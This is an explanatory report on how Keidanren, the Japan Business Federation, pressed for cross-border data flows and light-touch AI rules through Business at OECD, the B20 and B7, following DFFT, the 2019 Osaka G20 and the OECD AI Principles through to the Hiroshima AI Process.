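# Keidanren's international advocacy on AI and data governance: Business at OECD, the B20 and Data Free Flow with Trust

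## Keidanren and its channels to the OECD, G20 and G7

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is Japan's main association of large companies and industry bodies. Since 2018 it has argued, in Tokyo and abroad, for few barriers to moving data across borders, compatible national rules, and AI rules that do not hold back companies' use of the technology. Much of this work goes through three business groups that advise governments. Business at OECD advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of 38 mostly rich democracies. The B20 advises the G20 group of large economies, and the B7 advises the G7. In 2019 Japan's government took up a similar cause under the name Data Free Flow with Trust (DFFT), the idea that data should cross borders freely while privacy, security and intellectual property remain protected. Because Keidanren, the Japanese government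 and foreign business federations have often asked for much the same things, a phrase in an official text that matches a Keidanren request does not by itself show that Keidanren put it there.

Keidanren's members in April 2026 included 1,580 companies, 103 nationwide industry associations and the regional economic organisations of all 47 prefectures. It was founded in August 1946 to help rebuild the economy after the war, and took its present form in 2002 by merging with Nikkeiren, an employers' federation that dealt with labour relations. Its secretariat of 229 people is small for the range of subjects it covers, and senior executives of member companies chair the policy committees. In the June 2026 list from Keidanren (2026), executives of Hitachi, NTT and the retailer Seven & i co-chair the Committee on Digital Economy, while executives of Sumitomo Corporation, Sony and the paper maker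 Oji co-chair the one on Trade and Investment. Keidanren describes its job as building consensus in the business community, so a company's complaint has usually been softened somewhat before Keidanren raises it abroad.

### How a company's view reaches an OECD committee

The OECD develops policy in committees, one for each field, where officials from the member governments work towards consensus. Business has had a recognised place beside them since 1962, when, according to the OECD, a decision of its governing Council led to the creation of the Business and Industry Advisory Committee (BIAC). BIAC, which now calls itself Business at OECD, is a private organisation and stresses that it operates at arm's length from the OECD.

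The members of Business at OECD are national federations. *Competitive Through Connections* (2026), its annual report for 2025, lists 47 of them. Italy and Türkiye have three each, while Japan has only Keidanren, so a Japanese company that wants to take part through a national federation must go through Keidanren. International sector associations also belong, as "associate expert groups", and companies can become "Friends" of Business at OECD by giving money or lending staff. Two Japanese insurers, SOMPO and Daiichi Life, did so in 2025.

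A Japanese electronics firm that objected to how a draft OECD text treats transfers of personal data would first go to Keidanren's OECD advisory committee, also called BIAC Japan. In a January 2022 column in its monthly magazine, Keidanren described the committee as the pipeline between its own work and that of Business at OECD (BIAC), and said that member companies' dues fund the committee. Keidanren would then nominate a suitable person from the firm to one of Business at OECD's roughly 30 policy groups, whose subjects match those of the OECD's own committees. Alongside their regular job, that person might have to read several hundred pages of English and help draft the group's comments.

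The most important step for tracing influence is reaching agreement within the policy group, which also includes people from other countries' federations, sector associations and multinationals. Only a position they can all accept goes to the OECD committee, either in writing or through the business delegates who attend. According to Business at OECD's *2026 Policy Group Profiles* (2026), the Digital Policy Committee, which handles AI and data, meets online twice a month. Its members also attend the twice-yearly meetings of the OECD's Committee for Digital Policy and sessions of that committee's working parties. Government officials then decide, and Business at OECD can advise them but has no vote.

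By the time the electronics firm's objection reaches an official, it carries Business at OECD's name and probably a good deal of other people's wording. Business at OECD's *Innovation and Technology* web page lists six papers, including positions on government access to personal data (2021), on putting the OECD AI Principles into practice (2022) and on the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on advanced AI (2025). Only one of the six names a national body in its title, the foundation of the American federation. Keidanren may have shaped any of the others, but the titles don't show whether it did.

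Japanese companies and associations still took part in more than 140 OECD and BIAC meetings in fiscal 2020, by Keidanren's count. The pandemic made this easier because meetings moved online and participants didn't have to travel to Paris.

Seiji Inagaki of Daiichi Life, who chairs BIAC Japan, sits on the 15-member executive board of Business at OECD. The organisation meets the OECD's leadership and the member countries' ambassadors once a year. *Delivering Prosperity Through Economic Cooperation* (Business at OECD, 2025), which contains the speaker biographies for the February 2025 meeting, lists Keidanren's Teruko Wada as one of four federation representatives who set the scene, along with those from the United States, Germany and Mexico.

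### The B20 and the B7

The B20 and B7 are looser arrangements, organised one year at a time. Business organisations in the country that holds the G20 or G7 presidency convene their counterparts, oversee the drafting of recommendations, hold a summit, and then hand the role to the next host. In 2025 the Canadian Chamber of Commerce ran the B7, which met in Ottawa in May, and South African business ran the B20, which met in Johannesburg. Neither group has a formal basis like the OECD Council's 1962 decision. They have no standing right to a hearing, and governments can accept or ignore their recommendations.

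In exchange, the host federation gets unusual control over the agenda for a year and works close to its own government while that government drafts texts for the whole group. Keidanren had this position in 2019, with the B20 Tokyo Summit, and in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 and Keidanren hosted the B7. When another country holds the presidency, Keidanren is one federation among many, much as it is at the OECD.

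The channels also overlap. B20 hosts invite Business at OECD to join as a "network partner", and in 2025 its members sat on every B20 task force and co-chaired several. Keidanren can thus contribute to a B20 text both under its own name and through Business at OECD. Sometimes the same person works in both channels. The World Economic Forum's short biography *Ichiro Hara* describes a Keidanren managing director who had worked on the B7 and B20 "from the outset" while serving as a vice-chair of the Business at OECD Trade Committee. This overlap is efficient for Keidanren but makes it harder to work out who influenced whom, because agreement between a B20 paper and a Business at OECD paper may reflect the same few people writing both.

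### Keidanren's weight in Paris, and its request for priority

Keidanren's *Expectations of the OECD in an Increasingly Complex World* (March 2024), published for the sixtieth anniversary of Japan's accession to the OECD, reports that 60 people had registered with Business at OECD's policy committees through Keidanren. This total is cumulative across committees, so someone who sits on two may be counted twice. Ten of the 147 chairs and vice-chairs, just under 7 per cent, were affiliated with Keidanren. For comparison, Keidanren put the Japanese share of the OECD's own professional staff at 3.85 per cent at the end of 2021.

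Two years later, little had changed. The March 2026 profiles list 160 chairs and vice-chairs, 10 of them labelled "Japan". This count is not quite comparable with the earlier one, because a country label does not prove a link to Keidanren. By label, the United States had 32 posts, Germany 20 and Italy 14, which puts Japan fourth, slightly ahead of Britain and Switzerland.

| | March 2024 | March 2026 |
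|---|---|---|
| Chairs and vice-chairs in total | 147 | 160 |
| Japanese posts | 10 (affiliated with Keidanren) | 10 (labelled "Japan") |
| Share | 6.8% | 6.3% |

Nine of the ten in 2026 are vice-chairs. The other, Miho Naganuma of the electronics company NEC, co-chairs the Digital Policy Committee with Ulrik Vestergaard Knudsen of the Danish firm Netcompany. Hers is the most important post for AI and data, though she shares the committee's leadership with ten other people, including representatives of Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Deutsche Telekom. Three of the Japanese vice-chairs, on the trade, investment and employment committees, work for Keidanren itself. Such posts give a federation early access to drafts and some influence over what a group discusses, but they are not evidence of how often its view prevailed.

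In the 2024 paper, Keidanren asked the OECD to "prioritize" the opinions of Business at OECD, arguing that they reflect the interests of the business community and not of individual companies. It also wanted the OECD to consult business early, citing the 2023 revision of the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises as an example. By Keidanren's account, the first draft would have required companies to check for harms all the way down the value chain, including consumers, and business input led to requirements companies could meet.

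Keidanren also asked the OECD, when it listens to other stakeholders, to consider "imposing a certain level of accountability" on them in the public interest. A footnote gives one example, an explanation of beneficial ownership, meaning who ultimately owns or controls an organisation.

Keidanren's request does not make entirely clear which groups Business at OECD should come ahead of. The reason Keidanren gave suggests individual companies that lobby on their own account, but the sentence about other stakeholders suggests a wider group. On the wider reading, business would rank above trade unions, even though both have the same formal standing at the OECD. In a leaflet archived in 2019, the OECD named two formal consultative bodies, BIAC for business and the Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC) for labour. Keidanren's paper also acknowledges both as official advisory bodies. Non-governmental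 organisations, think-tanks and academics have no equivalent body and take part through committees and advisory groups.

The accountability rule would probably burden civil society groups most, and their formal position is already the weakest. There is a fair case for the rule, because officials should know whether a group with a neutral name represents a company or a foreign government. The same reasoning applies to business groups, but Keidanren proposed no matching requirement for Business at OECD, which takes voluntary contributions from companies, although it does publish their names. Business and labour sometimes cooperate at the OECD. In June 2025, Business at OECD and TUAC jointly hosted an event on how AI affects productivity and job quality.

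### Where Keidanren stood before 2019

Keidanren's work on AI began with anxiety about falling behind. In the spring of 2018 its task force was drafting principles for the use of AI, and on 8 May it set out the plan in a slide deck published by Japan's Cabinet Office, *Society 5.0実現に向けたAI活用原則の策定について* (2018). The title refers to drawing up AI principles for Society 5.0, Keidanren and the Japanese government's name for a society that applies digital technology to social problems and growth. Keidanren wrote that Japanese companies were a lap behind in AI research and development, and it headed one slide with a struggle for supremacy between American and Chinese firms. It was more hopeful on another slide, writing that Japan had tended to succeed in the second round of a technology and so needed a plan for winning that round.

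The task force had two aims. The first was to promote "Eastern" and Japanese values abroad. Keidanren had in mind a forum, evidently the Partnership on AI, where Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Apple and others sat with non-profit groups. Keidanren thought "Western" values dominated there, and Sony, the Japanese participant, would present the task force's ideas. The second aim was to define industry's position at home. A ministry and several academic societies had already published AI principles, mostly from a scholarly angle, but business did not produce its own until 2019.

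The project was partly ethical and partly competitive, and Keidanren was open about this. The slides present controlling AI's risks and the social responsibility of those who hold the technology alongside the search for a winning formula in the AI race. They give less detail about what the Japanese values were.

Keidanren already had a detailed position on data, in which three ideas recur. A hypothetical Japanese manufacturer with plants in Japan and two other countries illustrates them. Sensors on its machines record vibration, temperature and the identity of the operator on shift, and engineers in Japan want to pool all the readings to predict breakdowns.

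- *Data localisation* is a legal requirement to store or process data inside the country that imposes it. If the first foreign country has such a law, the manufacturer must at least pay for servers there. If the law also forbids sending copies out, the engineers in Japan never see that plant's readings.
- *Interoperability* leaves different national rules in place but makes them work together. The second country may protect the operators' personal data under a law quite unlike Japan's. If it accepts a certificate that the company already holds, the company can send the data without starting its compliance work again.
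- *Non-binding rules* are commitments that governments make without legal force. If all three countries endorse a declaration in favour of free data flows and the first keeps its localisation law anyway, it has broken no treaty, and the manufacturer has nothing to enforce.

Keidanren and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan had published joint views on cross-border data since 2012. In July 2018 they issued the *U.S.-Japan Internet Economy Private Working Group Joint Statement 2018*, in which they asked the Japanese and American governments to press for an end to data localisation. They named Brunei, China, Indonesia, Nigeria, Russia and Vietnam among the countries moving towards localisation. They argued that localisation laws act as trade barriers, raise costs and risks for companies, hurt small firms and start-ups most, and can slow growth in the country that passes them.

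The two groups' main request on personal data was for "harmonization", but the details look more like interoperability. They wanted more countries and companies to use the Cross Border Privacy Rules, a certification system of the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, and wanted that system to work alongside the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which had come into force two months earlier. They acknowledged public worry about privacy and misuse of data, and objected to protection that was either excessive or too weak.

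The statement sought binding rules as well as soft commitments. Its model was the electronic commerce chapter of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, under which parties must allow cross-border data transfers and may not demand local servers. Keidanren and the Chamber wanted those provisions to cover the financial sector too. But the United States was not a party to the agreement. For the rest of the world, the two groups looked to the G7, the G20, the OECD and APEC. Japan was about to take over the G20 presidency.

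## 2019: Data Free Flow with Trust and the B20 Tokyo Summit

The phrase Data Free Flow with Trust came from the Japanese government. In *'Defeatism about Japan is now defeated'*, his speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2019, Prime Minister Shinzo Abe said he wanted the G20 summit in Osaka that June to be remembered as the start of "world-wide data governance". He proposed a new process, the Osaka Track, "under the roof of the WTO" (World Trade Organization). In *Data Free Flow With Trust* (2025), Taro Kono, who was foreign minister at the time, also credits Abe with first setting out the concept.

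Keidanren had been asking for much of this for years. In March 2012, Keidanren (2012) and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan wanted governments to secure an interoperable and free flow of information for all countries, "including China and India". Their joint statement of July 2018 suggested the G20 as one place to pursue this. On 22 January 2019, the day before the speech, Keidanren published *Call for the Realization of Trade Policies for the New Era* (2019), a paper on WTO reform with a section on electronic commerce. In it, Keidanren urged Japan to use its G20 presidency to lead that reform.

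The January paper appeared too late to shape the speech, unless officials saw a draft. Asia News Network (2019) had already reported on 21 January that Abe would propose a framework for negotiating data rules among WTO members. The older requests are a more plausible influence, since officials had known about them for years, but Abe did not mention Keidanren in the speech.

Abe's proposal was also narrower than what Keidanren wanted. Personal data, and data containing intellectual property or national security intelligence, would stay under "careful protection", while anonymous medical, industrial and traffic data would cross borders freely. DFFT was for "non-personal data, needless to say". The manufacturer with plants in three countries could therefore send its vibration and temperature readings to Japan, but perhaps not the identity of the operator on shift. Keidanren had wanted both kinds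 of data to cross borders, with a certification system to protect the personal data. By May, in a speech published by the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, Abe was describing DFFT more loosely, as free flow "under rules we can all count upon". The G20 ministers' text in June did not separate personal from non-personal data.

### What the B20 asked for in Tokyo

Keidanren hosted the B20 at its building in Tokyo on 14 and 15 March. *Business 20 for Society 5.0* (2019), an article in the British Chamber of Commerce in Japan's magazine, *BCCJ Acumen*, lists federations from 25 other countries and the European Union among the attendees, along with international bodies including Business at OECD. The participants agreed on 24 pages of recommendations.

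The host's influence on the agenda is easy to see. The title of Keidanren's *B20 Tokyo Summit Joint Recommendations "Society 5.0 for SDGs"* (2019) joins its own slogan to the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, and the first policy chapter opens with frameworks for using data. (Two requests on trustworthy AI come later in the same chapter.)

The B20 made two requests on data that a government could accept without changing much. It wanted countries to make their security and privacy standards interoperable, "while respecting applicable legal frameworks" for privacy, data protection and intellectual property. It also supported an early start to WTO negotiations on electronic commerce, to reach a "high standard outcome" with as many members as possible.

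Two other requests would have limited what governments could do. The B20 wanted companies to choose where to put their computing facilities, which a data localisation law prevents. It also wanted governments to impose no customs duties on electronic transmissions. A film on a disc can attract import duty when it crosses a border, but a download of the same film attracts none because WTO members had agreed on a temporary moratorium. Governments that firmly promised not to charge these duties would give up a possible source of revenue.

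In 2018 Keidanren and the American Chamber had called for data localisation rules to be abolished. The B20 asked more mildly for "the independence of business decisions" about location. The 2018 statement had named six countries as moving towards localisation, and federations from four of them (China, Indonesia, Russia and Vietnam) were at the Tokyo meeting. Those federations would probably not have signed an attack on their own governments' laws.

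### Tsukuba and Osaka

The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June. Japan's proposals included much of what Keidanren wanted. Japan, the United States and other large economies called for agreement on cross-border data flows, a permanent ban on duties on electronic transmissions and a ban on data localisation, according to *G20貿易與數位經濟部長會議中各國針對跨境資料流通政策提出之建議* (劉 and 賴, 2019), a summary of the countries' proposals in a Taiwanese trade-law bulletin.

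India and South Africa objected that even the existing moratorium on duties harmed developing countries. India's commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, also told the meeting that support for free trade did not necessarily justify the free flow of data, according to Daily Excelsior's *Countries must have sovereign right to use data for welfare of people*.

The ministers agreed to much less than Japan had sought. In their statement (G20, 2019), they agreed that cross-border data flows raise productivity and innovation. They also acknowledged challenges over privacy, data protection, intellectual property and security, and promised to "cooperate to encourage the interoperability of different frameworks". They made no commitment on localisation or customs duties. They noted the electronic commerce talks already under way among some WTO members.

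Their response to the B20 was lukewarm. They took note of its recommendations "as a voice of the business sector" and added that countries held differing views on them. They explicitly credited the B20 on one point, cooperation between smart cities, which they described as "recommended by the Business 20 and the Urban 20" (the Urban 20 is a group of city governments).

The ministers' passage on data shares one notable phrase with the B20 text. In March the B20 wrote of the free flow of "data, information, ideas and knowledge", and in June the ministers used the same four nouns in the same order. They may have borrowed the phrase from the B20. But they opened the passage by reaffirming commitments from three earlier G20 meetings, so the phrase in both texts could come from older G20 language.

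At Osaka on 28 and 29 June, the leaders produced two documents. All the G20 members adopted the Leaders' Declaration, which repeated the main points of the Tsukuba passage on data. Seventeen of the 20 members and seven guests also signed a separate text, the *Osaka Declaration on Digital Economy* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2019), which launched the Osaka Track. India, Indonesia and South Africa did not sign, and The Japan Times (2019) called their absence conspicuous.

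The signatories committed to "international policy discussions" and to working towards WTO rules on electronic commerce, with substantial progress due by June 2020. The declaration makes no promise on localisation and does not contain the words "free flow" or "trust". China, Russia and Vietnam could sign it without giving up any of the laws that Keidanren had complained about a year earlier.

The signatories' goal, a "high standard agreement" with as many WTO members as possible, is very close to the B20 request. But the B20 was probably following governments. The leaders said they were confirming their commitment to the goal, and they were building on a joint statement by WTO members on 25 January, seven weeks before the B20 met.

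### The secretariat's scorecard

In July, for the B20 Tokyo Summit's *Responsiveness Fact Sheet* (2019), the B20 secretariat split the summit's recommendations into 119 requests and matched each with any passage from that June's G20 ministerial documents that seemed to answer it. It judged 61 requests reflected, 28 partly reflected and 30 not reflected. It counted the first two groups, 89 requests in all, as successes and reported an "achievement rate" of 74.8 per cent.

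That rate counts partial matches as full ones. Counting only full matches gives 51 per cent, and giving partial matches half credit gives 63 per cent. The results also vary a lot by subject. Of the 61 full matches, 23 came from the 31 requests on energy and the environment, many of which were about plastic waste in the sea. Only 10 came from the 37 requests on trade and investment.

The group on data frameworks has seven requests:

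| B20 request | Ministerial text the secretariat cited | Its mark |
|---|---|---|
| No customs duties on electronic transmissions; equal treatment of digital products | None | Not reflected |
| Interoperable security and privacy standards | Promise to encourage interoperability | Reflected |
| Free choice of where to place computing facilities | None | Not reflected |
| Private-sector methods of using data, such as blockchain | Support for investment in fibre-optic cables and 5G | Partly reflected |
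| WTO rules on electronic commerce | An exchange of views | Reflected |
| Multilateral agreement on digital taxation | Work programme towards a consensus | Reflected |
| Digital taxes on profits and not revenue | List of tax-design questions for negotiation | Reflected |

Two full matches on tax improve the overall tally of four requests reflected, one partly reflected and two not reflected. Of the five requests on data and electronic commerce, the secretariat counted two as reflected, one as partly reflected and two as missed.

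The secretariat was generous in counting one of the two successes. The B20 had supported "expediting efforts to timely launch WTO negotiations", and the secretariat cited a passage beginning "We exchanged views on various issues", but ministers can exchange views without agreeing to anything. There was better evidence elsewhere in the same statement, where the countries already in the WTO talks confirmed "their commitment to achieve progress". That would have justified a partial mark, perhaps a full one for those countries, but the G20 as a whole only noted the talks.

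On a strict reading, the B20 got one of its five data requests in full, the one for interoperability, and it is hard to tell whether a government has broken that promise. The two requests that clearly failed were for governments not to charge duties on downloads or dictate where servers are located. These were the most concrete trade commitments in the group, and compliance with them is easy to check. They failed because other G20 members would not agree to them, although Keidanren's own government had pushed for both at Tsukuba.

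Keidanren evidently did not consider the matter settled. In October it issued the *U.S.-Japan Internet Economy Private Working Group Joint Statement 2019* (2019) with the American Chamber and the US Chamber of Commerce. The statement repeated the B20's data requests almost word for word, including the two that had failed. The three groups called a permanent moratorium on tariffs a "supremely important objective".

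The scorecard has wider problems. The B20's secretariat was marking the B20's own work, so it had good reason to score generously. It gave four partial marks for a single sentence about working constructively on WTO reform, including one for a request on intellectual property, which the sentence doesn't mention. Every request counts the same, so a general wish to see more innovation counts as much as a ban on customs duties. The count was also incomplete. The secretariat put off scoring the requests on work because the labour ministers were not due to meet until September, and it left out the chapter on corporate integrity. It looked only at ministerial documents, although the leaders had already met by the time it published.

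Even a careful version would measure only agreement. The Japanese government chaired the G20 meetings and had announced DFFT before the B20 met, so many of the 61 matches could have come about without the B20. Showing influence would require something like drafts from before and after the B20's intervention, or an official's account of why the wording changed. The smart-cities passage comes closest to showing influence, because the ministers named the B20 as a source, though they also named the cities' group.

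### The governments that stayed out

Foreign Secretary Vijay Gokhale gave India's reasons on the day of the signing. He called data "a new form of wealth" and said that rules on it must take account of developing countries' needs, Business Standard reported. He also said that countries should discuss data within the WTO rather than outside it.

The signatories of the Osaka Declaration were themselves discussing rule-making at the WTO, so the disagreement was over who takes part. WTO members had set up a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998 that was open to all of them, and the organisation normally decides by consensus. The talks behind the Osaka Track were plurilateral, meaning that only the members that wanted new rules took part, 78 of the WTO's 164.

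Kanth (2019) sets out the developing countries' case in more detail in *South countries reject “Osaka Track” legitimising e-com pluri-talks*. Kanth wrote for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to that case, and relied heavily on unnamed officials. By this account, Japan circulated a "take-it-or-leave it" text before the summit, and the proposed rules followed the trans-Pacific trade agreement that Keidanren also used as its model. India, South Africa and Indonesia saw a threat to consensus decision-making, and many developing countries feared losing "policy space", the freedom to pass laws later that help their own digital industries grow.

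This argument is serious because a country with few large technology companies may not yet know whether it will want local data centres, a duty on imported digital services or privileged access to its citizens' data for domestic firms. It may find those options hard to recover if it signs them away early, but if it waits while others write the rules, it may later have to choose between joining on their terms and staying outside a large market. The 1998 programme is slow, but every member can block a result it can't accept.

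Indonesia's reasons for abstaining overlapped with India's but differed in emphasis. Anya (2019), in *Indonesia's G20 abstention result of data protection concerns*, attributed the decision to worries about protecting data.

India's position has weak points. Gokhale said the other BRICS countries shared India's view on the WTO, yet Brazil, Russia and China all signed the declaration. Palit (2019), writing for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, argued that by staying away India was losing the chance to shape the rules in its favour. The strength of that argument depends on how much a sceptical member could have influenced the talks from inside. If Kanth is right about how Japan handled the declaration, there was little room to change its text, but a long negotiation at the WTO might have offered more.

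The abstentions also show that a B20 consensus does little to commit governments. India, Indonesia and South Africa abstained even though business federations from all three had attended the Tokyo summit in March.

### The privacy complaint, and whether "trust" answers it

More than 400 organisations took part that year in the Civil 20 (C20), the G20's advisory group for civil society. In its policy recommendations, the C20 (2019) complained of "a virtual absence of regulations" against the unscrupulous use of personal information. It wanted the G20 to explore a global framework for privacy and consent, rules making digital companies liable for violations, and global governance open to all states.

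"Virtual absence" was an exaggeration, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had been in force for a year. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of priorities. Governments were working on an international process for trade in data but had no comparable process for protecting the people whose data would move. A person in a country with a weak privacy law would gain little from a promise that existing laws could work together.

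The C20 remained dissatisfied after the summit. In *No time to lose* (2019), issued on 29 June, it called for a global discussion that included civil society and covered human rights. The left-wing Japan Press Weekly's *G20 Osaka Summit declaration on digital economy ignores privacy protection* (2019) reports that C20 members gave the leaders one out of five for their work on the digital economy.

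Supporters of DFFT reply that the "trust" in the name already covers these worries. The World Economic Forum's *Paths Towards Free and Trusted Data Flows* (2020) makes this argument most clearly. Governments restrict data partly because they lack confidence that privacy, security and other domestic aims will be protected once it goes abroad. If countries can build that confidence, they have less reason to restrict data, so protection and openness support each other.

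This theory is reasonable, but the official texts of 2019 support it unevenly. Abe's Davos speech supports it best, because he excluded personal data from the free flow altogether. The ministers at Tsukuba named privacy and data protection, but as challenges to address so that they could "further facilitate data free flow". They set no minimum standard and gave individuals no new right or remedy. The Osaka Declaration, which launched the new process, does not mention privacy. Its signatories, including the European Union, could still have negotiated privacy rules later, and the EU had strong reason to insist on them. But they had promised none in June 2019, and the C20 was right on this point.

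The reply works better for the governments that stayed out. The ministers at Tsukuba wrote that "legal frameworks both domestic and international should be respected", and the leaders kept that wording at Osaka. Kanth says it was included to address the concerns of China, India and South Africa. It protects a country's right to keep its own rules, which is much of what India wanted, but it doesn't address India's objection to negotiating without the full WTO membership.

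The ministers' sentence also went further than the B20 had asked. The B20 had offered respect for laws on privacy, data protection and intellectual property, but the ministers' wording covered domestic legal frameworks on any subject, including data localisation laws. The secretariat marked this request as reflected, but a government could cite the ministers' sentence to defend the kind of law that Keidanren most wanted to remove.

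## Keidanren and the OECD AI Principles, from drafting to the Hiroshima AI Process

The G20 ministers at Tsukuba agreed more easily on AI than on data. On 9 June 2019 the G20 published AI principles as an annex, with a footnote that it "draws from the OECD principles and recommendations". The OECD had adopted its AI Principles in May. The footnote lists only the OECD as a source, although the B20 had made two requests on trustworthy AI in March. If Keidanren influenced the wording, it most likely did so in Paris, while the OECD was drafting in 2018 and early 2019.

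### Who sat in the expert group

An expert group worked out the scope of the OECD Principles. The OECD lists 55 members, 33 of them from national or European Commission delegations. Business at OECD had four seats, held by Barry O'Brien of IBM in Ireland, Carolyn Nguyen of Microsoft, and two people who worked on public policy, Ludovic Peran and Norberto Andrade. The OECD does not identify any of the four with Keidanren. It also invited individual experts, including people from OpenAI and DeepMind, but nobody on the list comes from a Japanese company.

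Japan's two members were academics, Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo and Susumu Hirano of Chuo University. The OECD also thanked Kentaro Kotsuki, who directed policy research at an institute of Japan's communications ministry.

No direct submission from Keidanren to the group is known. This is weak evidence that Keidanren did not contribute, because its comments would normally have appeared under Business at OECD's name. It may well have given input on the Principles, but this is undocumented.

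The indirect routes are documented to different degrees. Business at OECD certainly took part. Its *Statement to OECD Ministerial Council Meeting May 2019* (2019) praised the new AI guidance as the product of a multi-stakeholder process and cited the B20 Tokyo recommendations. The companies it names as making good use of digital technology include IBM, Microsoft and Deutsche Telekom but no Japanese firm, so the statement gives no sign of Japanese input on AI.

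Keidanren's input is better documented inside Japan. In May 2018 its task force presented slides to the government council that was preparing Japan's own AI principles. In a slide on "AI-Ready" organisations and society, Keidanren argued that companies would have to overhaul their structure, workflow and business models before they could benefit much from AI. The Government of Japan's *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published the following year, calls for a transformation into an "AI-Ready Society" where people can use AI "effectively and safely".

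Keidanren had shown an unusual phrase to the council responsible for the later text, and the text included it. This is better evidence of influence than anything in the Paris record, although council members could already have been using the phrase. The phrase does not appear in the G20 principles. They do include "human-centered", but many governments and companies were using that word by 2018.

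As a last step, the two academics or the ministry official would have had to take Japanese ideas to the OECD, which would have been a normal part of their job. The public list does not show which ideas, if any, they took, or whether any came from business.

### Keidanren's principles and the OECD's

Keidanren published its own principles on 19 February 2019, three months before the OECD adopted its text. Keidanren's *AI活用戦略* (2019), or AI utilisation strategy, has five:

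1. Use AI to achieve Society 5.0 and the Sustainable Development Goals.
2. Use AI for diversity and inclusion.
3. Make society, industry and companies AI-ready.
4. Develop "trusted quality AI".
5. Promote a proper understanding of AI.

Being AI-ready means having the people, data and organisation to get value from AI. A manufacturer isn't AI-ready if it buys a system to predict breakdowns but stores its sensor readings in incompatible formats and has no one who understands the results. Keidanren set out five levels of readiness for companies, covering managers, specialists, ordinary employees, and systems and data. It also wanted AI literacy for everyone and more open, standardised public data.

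"Trusted quality AI" is partly an ethical idea and partly a sales pitch. Keidanren thought Japanese firms had an advantage in shop-floor skill and in carefully fitting the parts of a system together, which would help them make AI that customers could rely on. It wanted companies to treat the social side of AI as a source of competitiveness rather than a cost.

The 2019 OECD text has five principles for everyone who develops or uses AI, followed by recommendations to governments. The G20 annex has the same two parts. The table compares the first part of the annex with Keidanren's slide summary of its own strategy.

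| Principle | Closest match in Keidanren's summary | Missing from Keidanren's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Society 5.0; diversity and inclusion | Little of substance |
| Human-centred values and fairness | Fair AI; attention to human rights at the design stage | Democratic values; labour rights |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparent AI; research on explainable AI; literacy | A way for people to challenge an outcome |
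| Robustness, security and safety | Trusted quality AI | Traceability of datasets and decisions |
| Accountability | Accountable AI; contracts dividing responsibility; accident insurance | Responsibility to people outside those contracts |

The overlap is wide but shallow. Most AI principles of the time promised fairness, transparency and safety, so the shared words prove very little.

The gaps tell us more. Suppose an employer's AI system rejects a job applicant. Under the G20 text, the applicant should be able to challenge the result with the help of plain information about how the system reached it. Keidanren emphasised contracts between the parties for settling who is responsible, and the applicant has no contract with the software's maker. Workers appear in Keidanren's summary mostly as people who need training. The G20 text refers to "internationally recognized labor rights" and, in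 the part for governments, to social dialogue. (Trade unions had two members in the expert group.)

Keidanren's favourite idea, AI-readiness, has no counterpart among the five principles in the first part. It is closer to the second part's recommendations on skills and digital infrastructure. The G20 said it "supports" the first part but only "takes note of" the second, so it gave the weaker endorsement to the material nearest to Keidanren's contribution.

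### Citing the OECD text abroad

In the October 2019 statement of the U.S.-Japan Internet Economy Private Working Group, Keidanren and its American partners called the OECD recommendations "a strong foundation" for dealing with AI's social challenges. In the same section, they asked both countries to become "AI-ready" societies. The OECD text was useful to business because both governments had already endorsed it and it was not binding, so business could use it to ask for common principles without inviting a new law.

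Keidanren seems to have argued differently in its comments to the European Commission on the AI white paper in June 2020 and the draft AI Act in August 2021. *AIの活用に関する経団連の考え方* (山田, 2021), a set of slides by a Keidanren official, summarises both sets of comments without citing the OECD Principles. Keidanren instead compared the European plans with its own strategy and found that they shared its goal of a trusted quality AI ecosystem.

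Keidanren argued that AI was a tool and that the risk came from how people used it, so the Commission should define high-risk applications or operators rather than "high-risk AI". It said that real datasets always contain some bias, and that companies should be free to use them once they had reduced it. It also warned that too much mandatory human involvement could slow innovation. On the draft Act, Keidanren wanted narrower and clearer lists of banned and high-risk systems. It also wanted providers that had carried out specified risk checks to be exempt from liability, for example when a customer used their product for a banned purpose without their involvement.

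The OECD text would have supported the point about human involvement, since it calls only for safeguards "appropriate to the context". Keidanren may have cited it in the full comments, but judging by the slides, it used the Principles to support a common position with American business, not to argue against European regulation.

### The Hiroshima AI Process and the 2024 revision

Keidanren returned to the subject in June 2023, prompted by ChatGPT. In *Using AI to Realize Society 5.0 for SDGs*, it called its 2019 principles "still universally applicable" and urged Japan to take the initiative on international rules for generative AI, at the OECD and in the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 had launched in May under Japan's presidency.

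Keidanren's *AI Utilization Strategy II* (2023) followed on 17 October. The goal was now an "AI-powered" society, one that uses AI everywhere as a matter of course. Keidanren accepted that governments should regulate uses that affect human life, human rights or other fundamental matters. It opposed excessive restriction of other uses, and wanted governments to respect companies' voluntary efforts and make use of soft law, meaning guidance without legal force. It also wanted Japan's rules to stay consistent with those elsewhere, and named the OECD's Working Party on AI Governance as one place to coordinate. (That is a later body than the 2018–2019 expert group, though it now uses the same initials.)

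The G7 leaders agreed on the Hiroshima framework on 30 October, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the American civil society group CAIDP. The framework includes guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The result suited Keidanren, but the October paper came out only 13 days before the agreement, too late to have shaped much of it. The June paper had a better chance of influencing it. Japan's government favoured a similar approach in any case. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, describes its AI policy as an agile, soft-law approach that emphasises international interoperability.

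Keidanren then tried to extend the G7 result to more countries. In its anniversary paper of 15 March 2024, it asked that the OECD AI Principles reflect the Hiroshima outcomes. It wrote that international coordination was necessary to avoid "excessive suppression of AI usage and innovation" as well as inconsistencies and loopholes between national rules.

These aims can conflict, because the simplest way to close a loophole is to extend the stricter country's rule to the laxer one. Keidanren presumably did not want that. It probably hoped that if the Hiroshima principles and code became a shared reference point for all 38 OECD members, fewer of them would write strict and incompatible laws of their own.

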